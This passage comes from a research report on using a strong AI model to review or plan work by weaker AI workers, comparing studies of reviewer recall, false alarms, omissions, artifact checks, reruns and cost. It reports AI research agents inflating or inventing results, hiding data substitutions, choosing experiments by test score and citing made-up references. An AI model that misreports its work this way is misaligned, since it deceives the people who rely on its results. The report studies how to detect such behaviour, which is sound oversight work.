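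Recall was highest for errors in experiments, at 85.2%, and lowest for small changes to equations, at 47.3%. The experimental errors included reversed causes, misread results and selective reporting. In one example, the researchers state that they repeated an experiment with different random seeds and reported the best run. A reviewer can recognise the fault from that sentence alone. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes another easy case, in which every model tested identified that a gesture-recognition paper's training and test data weren't independent. Ebadian and colleagues made subtler edits and removed the easiest ones from their benchmark, which helps explain the models' lower scores on it.

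Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid. Like Litvak, they didn't measure false alarms. They found that GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on weak machine-learning papers and 16 on strong ones, with strength judged by citations, awards and review scores. The number of comments is therefore related to a paper's quality, but a developer that sent work back for any comment would reject nearly everything. People who used a public version of OpenAIReview liked 407 comments and disliked 283. The most common reason for a dislike, according to a model that classified the dislikes, was that the comment described a problem that didn't exist.

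### Errors of omission

Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, he had removed the preregistration details (a public record of the study plan, made in advance) and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the favourable ones. A careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but none of the systems did.

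Models have trouble with omissions even in much simpler tasks. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models received a document and a copy with parts deleted, and often failed to identify what was missing, though a simple comparison program can do this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from correct ones, where 0.5 is guessing. For notes with omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Even the best version scored only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical to the patient.

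Omissions are a common way for an experiment to mislead. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a draft table from an ablation study, which adds or removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. The system scores 61.2 without three new modules, 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with all three. The draft is meant to conclude that A matters most. But three modules can be combined in eight ways, and the table covers only four. If B alone would also score 66, A might seem to matter most only because the researchers added it first. Every number in the table could be right, so the reviewer needs to notice that rows are missing.

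A developer can make omissions easier to see by requiring every worker to fill in the same form. The worker could record how many settings it tried for each method, which runs it discarded, what it measured and which comparisons it skipped. The reviewer could then look for blank or implausible entries. In the earlier example, it would see that the worker tried 50 settings for one method and only one for the other. None of these studies tested such a form, and a worker could fill it in wrongly, so the reviewer may need the logs to check it.

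### Are the reviewer's objections right?

The planted-error studies do not show how many of a reviewer's other comments are correct. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI models that could read each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

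| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more likely to be important. The comparison may favour the models, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and included more minor points. Even with this limit, between 14% and 18% of the models' criticisms were wrong. These percentages aren't false alarm rates in the sense used here, because the models never had to accept or reject a paper.

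The scientists complained most often that the models lacked knowledge of each field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing all its simulation settings, although experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep these internal. A developer could reduce such objections by writing its own conventions into the specification. The models also made the opposite of Litvak's error, claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Telling a reviewer to look harder for omissions may therefore produce more of these mistaken objections.

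The models also repeated one another. When two models reviewed the same paper, about 21% of the possible pairings between their criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three models together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer raised. But 26% of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer made, and about 82% of those were correct.

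Kim and colleagues then built an automatic benchmark from 78 of the papers to measure how many of the human reviewers' best criticisms a model also raises. OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 raised 41% of them, whereas the same combination caught 68% of the planted errors in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because human reviewers seldom raise the same points as one another and a model may find other valid ones. But the difference is a reason to doubt that a reviewer catching 70% of planted errors would also find 70% of the problems experts care about.

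In this test, GPT-5.4 raised more of the experts' points when it was allowed more comments. With a limit of five, it raised 27% of the points, and an AI judge rated 94% of its criticisms correct, significant and well supported. In Kim and colleagues' improved reviewing system, which allowed 15, it raised 42% of the points, and the share of criticisms that met this standard stayed about the same. It wrote only about seven criticisms per paper, so the higher limit gave a worker little more to read.

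## Does the reviewer need the code, logs and data, or only the report?

The reviewer needs the code, logs and data as well as the report, because some of the most damaging errors can't be detected from the report alone. But it doesn't have to read all of them itself. A simple program outside the enclave can compare a report's numbers with the logs more reliably than a model can.

### Four depths of review

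A reviewer can read the report alone, the report with the code, or the report with the code, logs and data. In the deepest review, someone also reruns the experiment independently. For each depth, the table lists the errors that first become visible and a rough cost.

| Depth | Errors that first become visible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | Contradictions in the text, and design flaws that the worker describes openly | $0.14 |
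| Report and code | Differences between the described method and the program | $0.57 |
| All artifacts | Invented numbers, selective reporting and faulty data | about $14 |
| Independent rerun | Results that don't reproduce | $1,152 and two days |

The first three costs cover only reading, at the list price for Claude Mythos 5.1. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 276 scientific papers with their code. The median paper had 14,200 tokens, and the median for paper and code together was about 56,900. Complete logs can be far longer. In the earlier example of a medium-sized experiment, the worker read a million new tokens and wrote 400,000, so a full record would have 1.4 million. Reading it would cost over a third of the $40 it would cost to have the strong model do the experiment itself. The last row is the two-day training run from the earlier example.

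### What automated researchers leave out of their papers

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program must classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively.

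The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these runs it had used only part of the data provided or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reviewer with only the paper would see a method that beat the best known score by 20 points or more. Reading the code would let the reviewer check which dataset the program loaded.

Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they wrote up. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing an experiment by its test score inflates the result in the same way as reporting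 the luckiest of 30 runs. If the paper describes only the chosen experiment, a reviewer can't tell from it that there were four others.

The researchers then tested how much the logs and code help a reviewer. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and its instructions described the flaw to look for. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code together.

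| Flaw | Recall, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

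The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the artifacts. For selective reporting, recall doubled while false alarms hardly changed, so the reviewer was using the new information rather than just being readier to object.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of artifacts for some flaws. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If they left the paper unchanged, no reviewer could have found the leakage from the paper alone. They also gave the reviewer the logs and code together, so we can't tell from the results how much each helped. A stronger reviewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably make better use of the artifacts, but it still couldn't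 learn from the paper alone what the worker left out.

### Invented results in 117 papers

Newer models make some of the same mistakes. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents each write 39 computer-science papers, three on each of 13 topics. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic tool, scored the papers on a ten-point scale from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its artifacts by hand, and the percentages in the table come from that inspection.

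| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match its artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 when reviewers saw only the text. Its lead over Codex shrank from half a point to a tenth of a point when reviewers also saw the artifacts. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

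Access to the artifacts may not fully explain the lower scores, because different reviewers gave them and may have been harsher. Comparing topics gives better evidence of the artifacts' effect. When reviewers had the artifacts, all three agents scored higher on topics that needed only CPUs than on those that needed GPUs. When the Stanford tool read only the text, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher on the GPU topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers on the GPU topics because those fields are well established, but the agents' experiments there more often fail or remain incomplete.

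The reviewer needs different materials to detect each of the four problems. Most underpowered experiments can be recognised from the report alone, which may describe a single small dataset or one random seed. Codex often called its own papers pilot studies. To find a departure from the plan, the reviewer needs the plan itself, because the worker may have dropped a promised comparison without mentioning it. To check references, the reviewer has to search publication databases. The reviewer can find a mismatch between the report and the work only by checking the code, logs and data. Examples include a number that differs from the results file, a baseline that the worker never ran or a component missing from the code.

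Kimi Code's mismatch rate was about 15 times Codex's, so a developer would have to measure the rate for each worker. The developer should also give reviewing agents read-only access to the artifacts, as in this set-up, because the Qwen Team's reviewer occasionally repaired a worker's code before scoring it.

### Comparing the report with the code

A reviewer with access to the code may still miss where it departs from the report. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 635 mismatches between papers and their code. Of these, 92 were real ones reported on GitHub or in published attempts to reproduce a paper, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by editing code. In one real case, the paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and adds another, but the code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which limits what the layer can do. The code runs without errors and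 the paper doesn't contradict itself, so a reviewer has to compare the two to find the mismatch.

The researchers gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of mismatches between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones, but it had written them, which may have given it an advantage. Without the paper, the leading models' recall on real mismatches fell by 19 percentage points on average, or about half. They still found some because code often comes with a summary of the paper, and they may have been trained on the paper itself.

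Steps that the paper describes but the code lacks were the easiest to find. A reviewer can look for each described step in the code. The hardest to find were important steps in the code that the paper leaves out, because the reviewer has to decide which of the program's many details were important enough to mention. Models have similar trouble noticing omissions within a paper. Recall also fell as the papers and code became longer, which is a reason not to give a reviewer files it doesn't need.

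When a model did report a mismatch, it was usually right. For 20 papers, the researchers checked the models' other claims by hand and added the confirmed ones to the known mismatches, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 51% of these, and 88% of its claims were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41%, and 95% of its claims were correct. True recall is probably lower, because the 129 exclude any mismatch that neither a person nor a model had found. A developer should therefore act on most reported mismatches but treat an empty list as only weak evidence that there are none.

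Models reviewing statistical scripts have shown the opposite pattern. *The Replication Trap* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026, cited by Dong) tested reviewing models on statistical analyses with planted flaws. The models caught nearly all the flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If 10 of 100 scripts were flawed, such a reviewer would catch about 10 but also flag 15 to 45 of the 90 correct ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken. The two studies differ in material and instructions, but whether the flaws were planted or natural probably matters too, since reviewers have also caught planted bugs far more often than natural ones in ordinary code.

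### Tracing numbers to their sources

A program can check a report's numbers against their sources with almost no effort from the strong model. Dong tested a system in which the worker names the file and quotes the line that each number in its report came from. A program then opens the file and checks whether the number is there. If a report gives an accuracy of 84.2% but the cited line of the log has 82.4%, the program rejects it.

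To test this check, Dong took 74 correct solutions to problems in SciCode, the collection of scientific programming tasks, and made each into a small research package containing the program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log no longer agreed, for example because two digits had been swapped. In the other 25, all three gave the same false value, either a thousand times too large or 5% off, and only the program would have produced the right number.

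| Package | Number | Flagged by the tracing program | Flagged by the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent numbers | 49 | 49 | not measured separately |
| Consistent false number | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| No planted fault | 74 | 0 | 12 |

The program caught every inconsistency and raised no false alarms, but it missed all 25 consistent falsehoods. GPT-5.6 Terra, the reviewing model, caught 23 of them in four readings, and its reasoning about the fault was sound in 21 cases. The model's result on the inconsistent packages doesn't fairly measure its own ability because its instructions already included the program's findings.

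Terra usually found a false value by working out the answer itself. In one package, the program computed the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Terra calculated 1 from the code, but the reported value was 1,000. Terra could do this because each program was short and produced a single number or a list of at most ten. A model can't work out the score of a two-day training run this way. It can only judge whether the reported score is plausible, and it would probably miss many values that were 5% off.

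Dong read all 12 of Terra's flags on the supposedly sound packages and found that eight identified real defects he had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label, while four were mistaken. A developer that measures its reviewer's false alarm rate should likewise read the flags before counting them as errors, because some may identify real defects in its test packages.

A worker in Dong's test could make a false report match the log only because the log was as easy to change as the report. The developer could prevent this by having its research machines record each run automatically, in storage that workers can't edit. The tracing program would then catch an invented number, because the log would have no matching line. The developer would still need another check for wrong numbers that the experiment really produced, since a program with a faulty formula writes its wrong answer into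 a genuine log.

### Checking the data

Dong also compared a program with a reviewing model at finding faults in data. He drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four scientific tables, including measurements of concrete strength and of noise from aircraft wings. Each sample came with a description of every column and its units. Half of the samples were clean, and each of the others contained one of seven faults. He wrote the checking program from the descriptions before creating any samples.

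The program flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and none of the clean ones. Terra flagged 65 of the faulty samples and 4 of the clean ones in four readings. Together they flagged 112 faulty samples, or 80%.

The program did better on faults that a simple rule can describe. It caught all the duplicated rows, impossible negative values, rounded columns and codes such as −999 that stand for missing data. Terra caught no duplicated rows, since finding them means comparing many rows. But it caught 18 cases of mixed units or swapped columns that the program missed. In one sample from a table of superconducting materials, Dong had converted the mean radius of three atoms to a larger unit, so the table listed a mean of 1.6 picometres for radii that spanned 135 picometres. Terra reasoned that this was impossible.

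Neither caught any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled some of the values to be predicted. Each shuffled value was still plausible on its own but was in the wrong row. In a real experiment, this error could make a good method look useless.

A weaker model did this job badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples, and in at least 48 of these it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows. A short program can count rows without error, so a developer has no reason to ask any model to do it.

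### What a rerun can and can't settle

Rerunning the worker's program tests whether it produces the reported result. In Dong's packages, a rerun exposed 70 of the 74 faulty reports. It missed the other four because the correct outputs were close to zero and the comparison ignored very small differences. If a training run's score normally varies by a point between runs, a rerun can't expose a report that adds half a point to the score.

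A rerun also repeats any bug in the program. If the test data leaked into the training data, the second run will give the same inflated score. To avoid this, a different worker can write a new program from the report and the data without seeing the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents largely recovered the published results, though their success varied between models and papers. Some failures came from the agents' mistakes and others from papers that didn't describe the analysis fully.

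A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the original result is wrong. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues report a reproduction rate of only 37% for AI working alone, which they consider a lower bound on what AI can do. Suppose 90 of 100 results are sound, and a worker reproduces 37% of the sound ones and none of the others. It would reproduce 33 results and fail on 67, of which 57 would be sound. The strong model would have to examine all 67 failures to find the ten real errors. A successful reproduction is much more informative, because two independently written programs seldom produce the same wrong number by chance. They may still produce the same wrong number if both workers misread the task in the same way, which is more likely if the workers are related models.

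### Dividing the work between programs and the strong model

Programs should check everything that a fixed rule can decide, and the strong model should receive their results along with the report and code. These checks would have to run outside the enclave anyway, because the draft standard for enclaves would prevent the reviewer from running submitted programs inside. The table shows one possible way to divide the work.

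| Possible error | Check outside the enclave | Question for the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Match each number to a log that the worker can't edit | Is the logged number plausible, given the code? |
| Selective reporting | List every run with its settings and score | Do the reported runs fairly represent the rest? |
| Departure from the plan | List planned experiments that have no run | Does the missing experiment weaken the conclusion? |
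| Difference between method and code | Confirm that the files cited for each step exist | Does the code do what the report describes? |
| Faulty data | Look for duplicates, impossible values and test questions in the training data | Do the values make sense together? |
| Result that doesn't reproduce | Rerun the program and compare the outputs | Is the difference due to chance or a fault? |

The list of runs would save the most reading. If a program condensed the 1.4-million-token record to a 5,000-token table, the strong model could read it for five cents instead of $14, and could ask for a particular part of the log if it had a question about the table. Luo and colleagues gave their reviewer full logs, and nobody has tested whether reviewers detect selective reporting as well from such a table.

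Work that fails a fixed check can go back to the worker without using any of the strong model's time. Dong's two programs flagged no clean packages or samples, so these rejections should rarely be wrong, although ordinary research files are less tidy than his. But the reviewer should not trust work more because it passed. The programs check that the numbers agree with their sources, and a worker that keeps revising its report until it passes will make them agree whether or not the result is right.

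Giving the reviewer more artifacts also brings more of the worker's text into the enclave, including anything misleading the worker picked up while working. A fixed format, such as a list of runs and scores, leaves much less room for such text than raw logs do.

The strong model can also propose new checks. It couldn't find Dong's shuffled values by reading, but it could write a short program that predicts each value from the other columns and lists the rows that fit worst. A machine outside the enclave would run the program and send back the list. This would take the strong model a few hundred tokens, and the developer could reuse the program on every later dataset of the same kind.

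## Is reviewing enough, or must the strong model also direct the work?

Reviewing is enough only if the weaker models often succeed on their own. If they don't, the strong model can usually achieve more by also planning the work. In one direct comparison, planning and reviewing together used about twice as many of the strong model's tokens as reviewing alone.

### When workers seldom succeed

A reviewer can reject a weaker model's bad work, but its comments improve that work only if the weaker model knows how to act on them. If the task is beyond the weaker model's ability, the reviewer will either reject each attempt or miss its errors.

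If only 10 of 100 submissions are sound, the earlier reviewer, with a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%, accepts 9 of the sound ones and about 22 of the defective ones, so roughly 70% of the accepted work is wrong. It also reads 11 submissions for each sound one it accepts. At the earlier prices for a medium-sized experiment, those 11 reviews cost $28 and the workers' attempts $111, while the strong model could do the experiment itself for $40. The reviews would take 74 minutes of the strong model's writing time, more than half of what the experiment would take. Even if weak workers' errors are easier to catch, that doesn't help much when there is little sound work to accept.

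### Reviewing with and without a plan

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) tested both arrangements on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from Python projects. A task counts as solved if the fix passes the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strong model and GPT-5-mini was the worker.

With review only, the worker attempted a fix, and Sonnet read the changed lines and a summary of the worker's steps. It then approved the fix or sent comments for another attempt. When Sonnet also directed the work, it first gave workers two or three questions about the code to investigate. After up to three rounds of questions, it wrote a plan that named the cause of the problem, the files to change and, ideally, the exact changes. The worker carried out the plan, and Sonnet reviewed the result, allowing up to three attempts.

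| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Strong-model tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 51% | 0 |
| Worker with review only | 53% | about 3,000 |
| Worker with planning and review | 62% | about 6,600 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | about 30,000 |

For every 100 tasks, review solved two more than the worker alone and used 300,000 of Sonnet's tokens, or 150,000 per extra task. Planning and review together solved 11 more, using 60,000 tokens per extra task. Having Sonnet do everything solved nine more, using 333,000 tokens per extra task.

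The plans seem to have helped because a stronger model wrote them, not just because the worker spent longer on each task. When GPT-5-mini planned for another copy of itself, the pair used about five times as many tokens as one copy working alone, but solved 21 of 50 tasks compared with the single copy's 22.

The gap between review only and no review is too small to interpret, as is the difference between 62% and 60%. With 200 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so review may have had no effect or a considerably larger one than the one measured. Liu worked alone, estimated the token counts from typical prompt and session lengths, and used an older benchmark whose public fixes the models may have seen in training. Liu also chose the instructions for the fuller arrangement by comparing versions on 50 tasks, which may have made that arrangement look better.

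Sonnet's reviews were also not very thorough, because it couldn't open the project's files. In Yang and colleagues' study, the reviewers that found most of the known bugs could search the whole project. Liu had removed Sonnet's file access because it tended to read a file and wrongly declare the bug already fixed on five trial tasks. In the fuller arrangement, Sonnet learned about the files from the workers' reports, so some of the nine-point gain over review alone may have come from better-informed reviews rather than the plan.

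Having the strong model do the tasks itself would have recovered few of the remaining failures in Liu's test. Of the 50 tasks given both to the worker with planning and review and to Sonnet working alone, the worker failed 18, and Sonnet solved only one of those.

### Should the advice come early or late?

Another experiment found more value in advice given late in the work. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as its adviser. Pro saw the record of the work so far and replied with an assessment and recommended next steps, but Flash wrote all the code.

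| When the adviser helped | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Never | 18% |
| At the start | 24% |
| At the start, at the end and when work stalled | 41% |
| At moments chosen by a trained controller | 48% |
| Strong model did the work itself | 62% |

The controller was a small program that used earlier runs to learn when advice was worth its cost. It requested more than half of its advice just before Flash submitted its work. When Flash received about the same amount of advice at random moments, it solved only 28% of the tasks. On customer-service tasks, the controller requested 82% of its advice in the middle of the work, so the best time depends on the task.

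Early advice alone added 6 points in this experiment, and later advice added another 17. But the later advice included instructions for what the worker should do next, so it went beyond accepting or rejecting the work. Sowietzki and colleagues didn't test advice given only at the end, so their results don't show that a late review would have been enough by itself.

Workers also ignore advice. With the trained controller, this was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures on the programming tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) similarly reports that agents working from a plan followed its structure in only a minority of runs, and less often when the plan was long. A strong model that plans the work therefore still needs to check that the worker followed the plan.

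How much a plan helps also depends on how hard it is to carry out. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 planned solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, carried them out. The pair got 80.6% right, at about a fifth of the cost of using Opus for both jobs, which got 80.2%. On tasks that needed many tools, the choice of model carrying out the plan mattered more than the choice of planner. AI experiments also need many tools, so a good plan may help a weak model less in research than in mathematics.

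### Handing over searches and tests

The strong model can instead do the difficult part of the work itself and delegate the routine steps. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a system in which GPT-6.1 Sol writes the code changes and a small model searches the project, reproduces bugs and runs tests. The small model returns a short report, and Sol decides whether to rely on it.

On 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Sol solved 29 both with and without Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. With Qwen, Sol's cost fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and the average number of calls to Sol fell from 176 to 47. With MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, Sol solved 30 tasks at almost the same cost.

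These small models would have done poorly as workers in a review-only arrangement. When they worked alone on 30 of the DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. A reviewer would have had no correct solutions to accept from MiniCPM, but Sol could still use it to find files and run tests.

Most of the saving came from a short instruction telling Sol to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. Without that instruction, Sol and MiniCPM solved only 22 tasks, seven fewer than Sol alone. Delegation saved less with Claude Opus 5.5, reducing its cost only to 69%, because Opus planned before acting and already made far fewer calls. Across three programming benchmarks, Sol saved the most on long tasks. On tasks where Sol alone would have made more than 200 calls, its typical cost fell to about a quarter, which is encouraging for experiments with many steps.

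*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) also found that cheap models were better at gathering information than at writing code. Teams had to rebuild whole programs from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol led each team and delegated work to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna only explored how the program behaved, the team achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team made over Sol alone, for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more. When Luna tested the finished program, the score hardly changed.

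Liu's worker wrote useful code under a strong model's direction, but its tasks were fixes to existing projects. In the experiment by Samway and colleagues, Sol had to combine the workers' code into a new program. Research code could resemble either case. Changing one setting in an existing training program is like Liu's tasks, while building a new experiment is closer to the task in Samway's experiment.

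Delegating routine steps doesn't save enough for just a few copies of the strong model to supervise many workers. If the number of copies falls in proportion to cost, a developer with 100 copies would still need 33. Under the earlier assumptions about theft, that would lower the chance of at least one copy being stolen in a year from 63% to 28%. The strong model also edits code step by step, which the draft enclave standard forbids inside the enclave, so it would have to send every edit and command to a machine outside.

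### Letting the strong model choose the experiments

The strong model needs far less time if it only decides what the workers try next. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested a system in which an "Advisor" reads a summary of past results and assigns experiments to three workers. A separate program scores everything the workers produce. In two long runs with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the Advisor accounted for 1.2% and 2.3% of the cost.

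Its assignments still helped. Zhang and colleagues stopped the system partway through a task, then continued from that point both with and without the assignments. Over the same number of additional tokens, the system made 10% to 84% less progress without them, partly because workers repeated one another's experiments.

They also compared workers at an equal total cost of $100, with GPT-5.5 as the Advisor each time. On rewriting the program Git in the language Zig, workers using the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored 20.88 and GPT-5.5 workers scored 19.68. GPT-5.5 workers did better at making a program run faster on a simulated chip. Cheaper workers can make more attempts for the same money, which seems to make up for their lower ability on some tasks but not others. This evidence is weak because most of the system's configurations had only one run, and a repeat could reverse a gap of 1.2 points.

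The enclave arrangement is meant to reduce use of the strong model, so an equal-cost comparison also understates the case for cheap workers there. The GPT-5.5 workers in this test ran the same model as the Advisor, so choosing them would increase use of the strong model, even on tasks where they scored higher.

All these tasks had a program that could score results, so the strong model didn't have to review anything. Few research questions have such a program. If the Advisor had to judge each result by reading the code and logs, its share of the work would be much larger.

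### Could a late review have rescued weak research?

The hardest case for a reviewer is a competent experiment that was a poor choice from the start. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

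The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time documenting a negative result.

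A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Its final reviews included most of the experts' main criticisms, but mixed them with many minor ones. The two agents writing the papers needed to redesign the research, but they mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to one of the outside reviewing tools, which recommended accepting early drafts.

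A late review could therefore have kept these papers out of the developer's results, but probably wouldn't have made them good. The agents had more than half of their model budget left, enough to start again, but in the one case where an agent used extra time to test a new method, the method failed. A review after the first 14 hours would have had a better chance of making the papers good. The reviewer could have told the second agent that tests on artificial data were too weak to rule out its six approaches, with more than 100 hours left to test them properly.

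A stronger reviewer might also have given better instructions. Opus 4.8 wrote both the papers and the internal reviews, so the experiment didn't test whether a more capable model could have turned complaints into a new research design. In an enclave arrangement, the workers would be weaker than the reviewer. If even Opus 4.8 couldn't redesign its research after criticism, the strong model would probably have to write the new design itself.

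Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question failed in much the same way. All the papers were poor, so the study also didn't test whether the AI reviewers would accept a good one.

### How much strong-model time does each arrangement need?

The table compares each arrangement's use of the strong model with the use required for the strong model to do the same tasks alone.

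| Arrangement | Source | Strong model's use | Tasks solved | Solved by strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | Liu | 10% of tokens | 53% | 60% |
| Planning and review | Liu | 22% of tokens | 62% | 60% |
| Delegating routine steps, GPT-6.1 Sol | Gu and Lin | 33% of cost | 58% | 58% |
| Delegating routine steps, Claude Opus 5.5 | Gu and Lin | 69% of cost | 76% | 68% |

The two experiments used different tasks and measured different quantities, so the most reliable comparison is between Liu's two arrangements. Planning multiplied the strong model's token use by 2.2. If the same factor applied to the $2.50 review in the earlier example, planning and reviewing a medium-sized experiment would cost $5.50 and take less than 15 minutes of the strong model's writing time, compared with more than two hours to do the experiment itself.

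Whether planning is worth the extra time depends on whether the developer needs particular results. In Liu's experiment, review alone used about 5,700 strong-model tokens per solved task, while planning and review together used about 10,600. A developer with many interchangeable ideas to test could use review alone and let the workers fail at some of them. A developer that needs the answer to one particular question should plan, because a failed attempt would delay everything that depends on that answer.

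Planning saves the strong model's time overall if it raises the workers' success rate enough. With the worker that succeeds 10% of the time, the strong model's reviews cost $28 for each sound result it accepts. If a plan raised the success rate to 50%, plans and reviews together would cost about $12 per result, even with a new plan for every attempt. If the plan raised the rate only to 15%, they would cost $41, slightly more than having the strong model do the experiment itself.

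Planning suits an enclave better than delegating routine steps, because a plan is a short text that the strong model can write without running code. But a model that reviews work done to its own plan may overlook the plan's flaws, just as reviewers often miss their own mistakes. A model from a different family could review the plan before the workers start, while it is still easy to change.

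## How many workers can one reviewer serve?

One reviewer can serve about 16 workers if each worker takes four hours to produce a submission and each review takes 12 minutes. The number falls if the reviewer rejects a lot of work, because rejected work comes back for another review. Even at 16 workers per reviewer, a developer with tens of thousands of workers would need well over a thousand reviews running at once.

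### What each accepted result costs

Let *p* be the share of submissions that are correct, *r* the reviewer's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. Let *v* be the strong model's cost for one review and *G* its cost for doing the task itself. The reviewer then accepts this share of submissions:

*a* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

The first term is the correct work that the reviewer accepts, and the second is the defective work that it misses. One accepted result takes 1/*a* reviews on average, which gives two formulas:

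strong-model cost per accepted result = *v*/*a*

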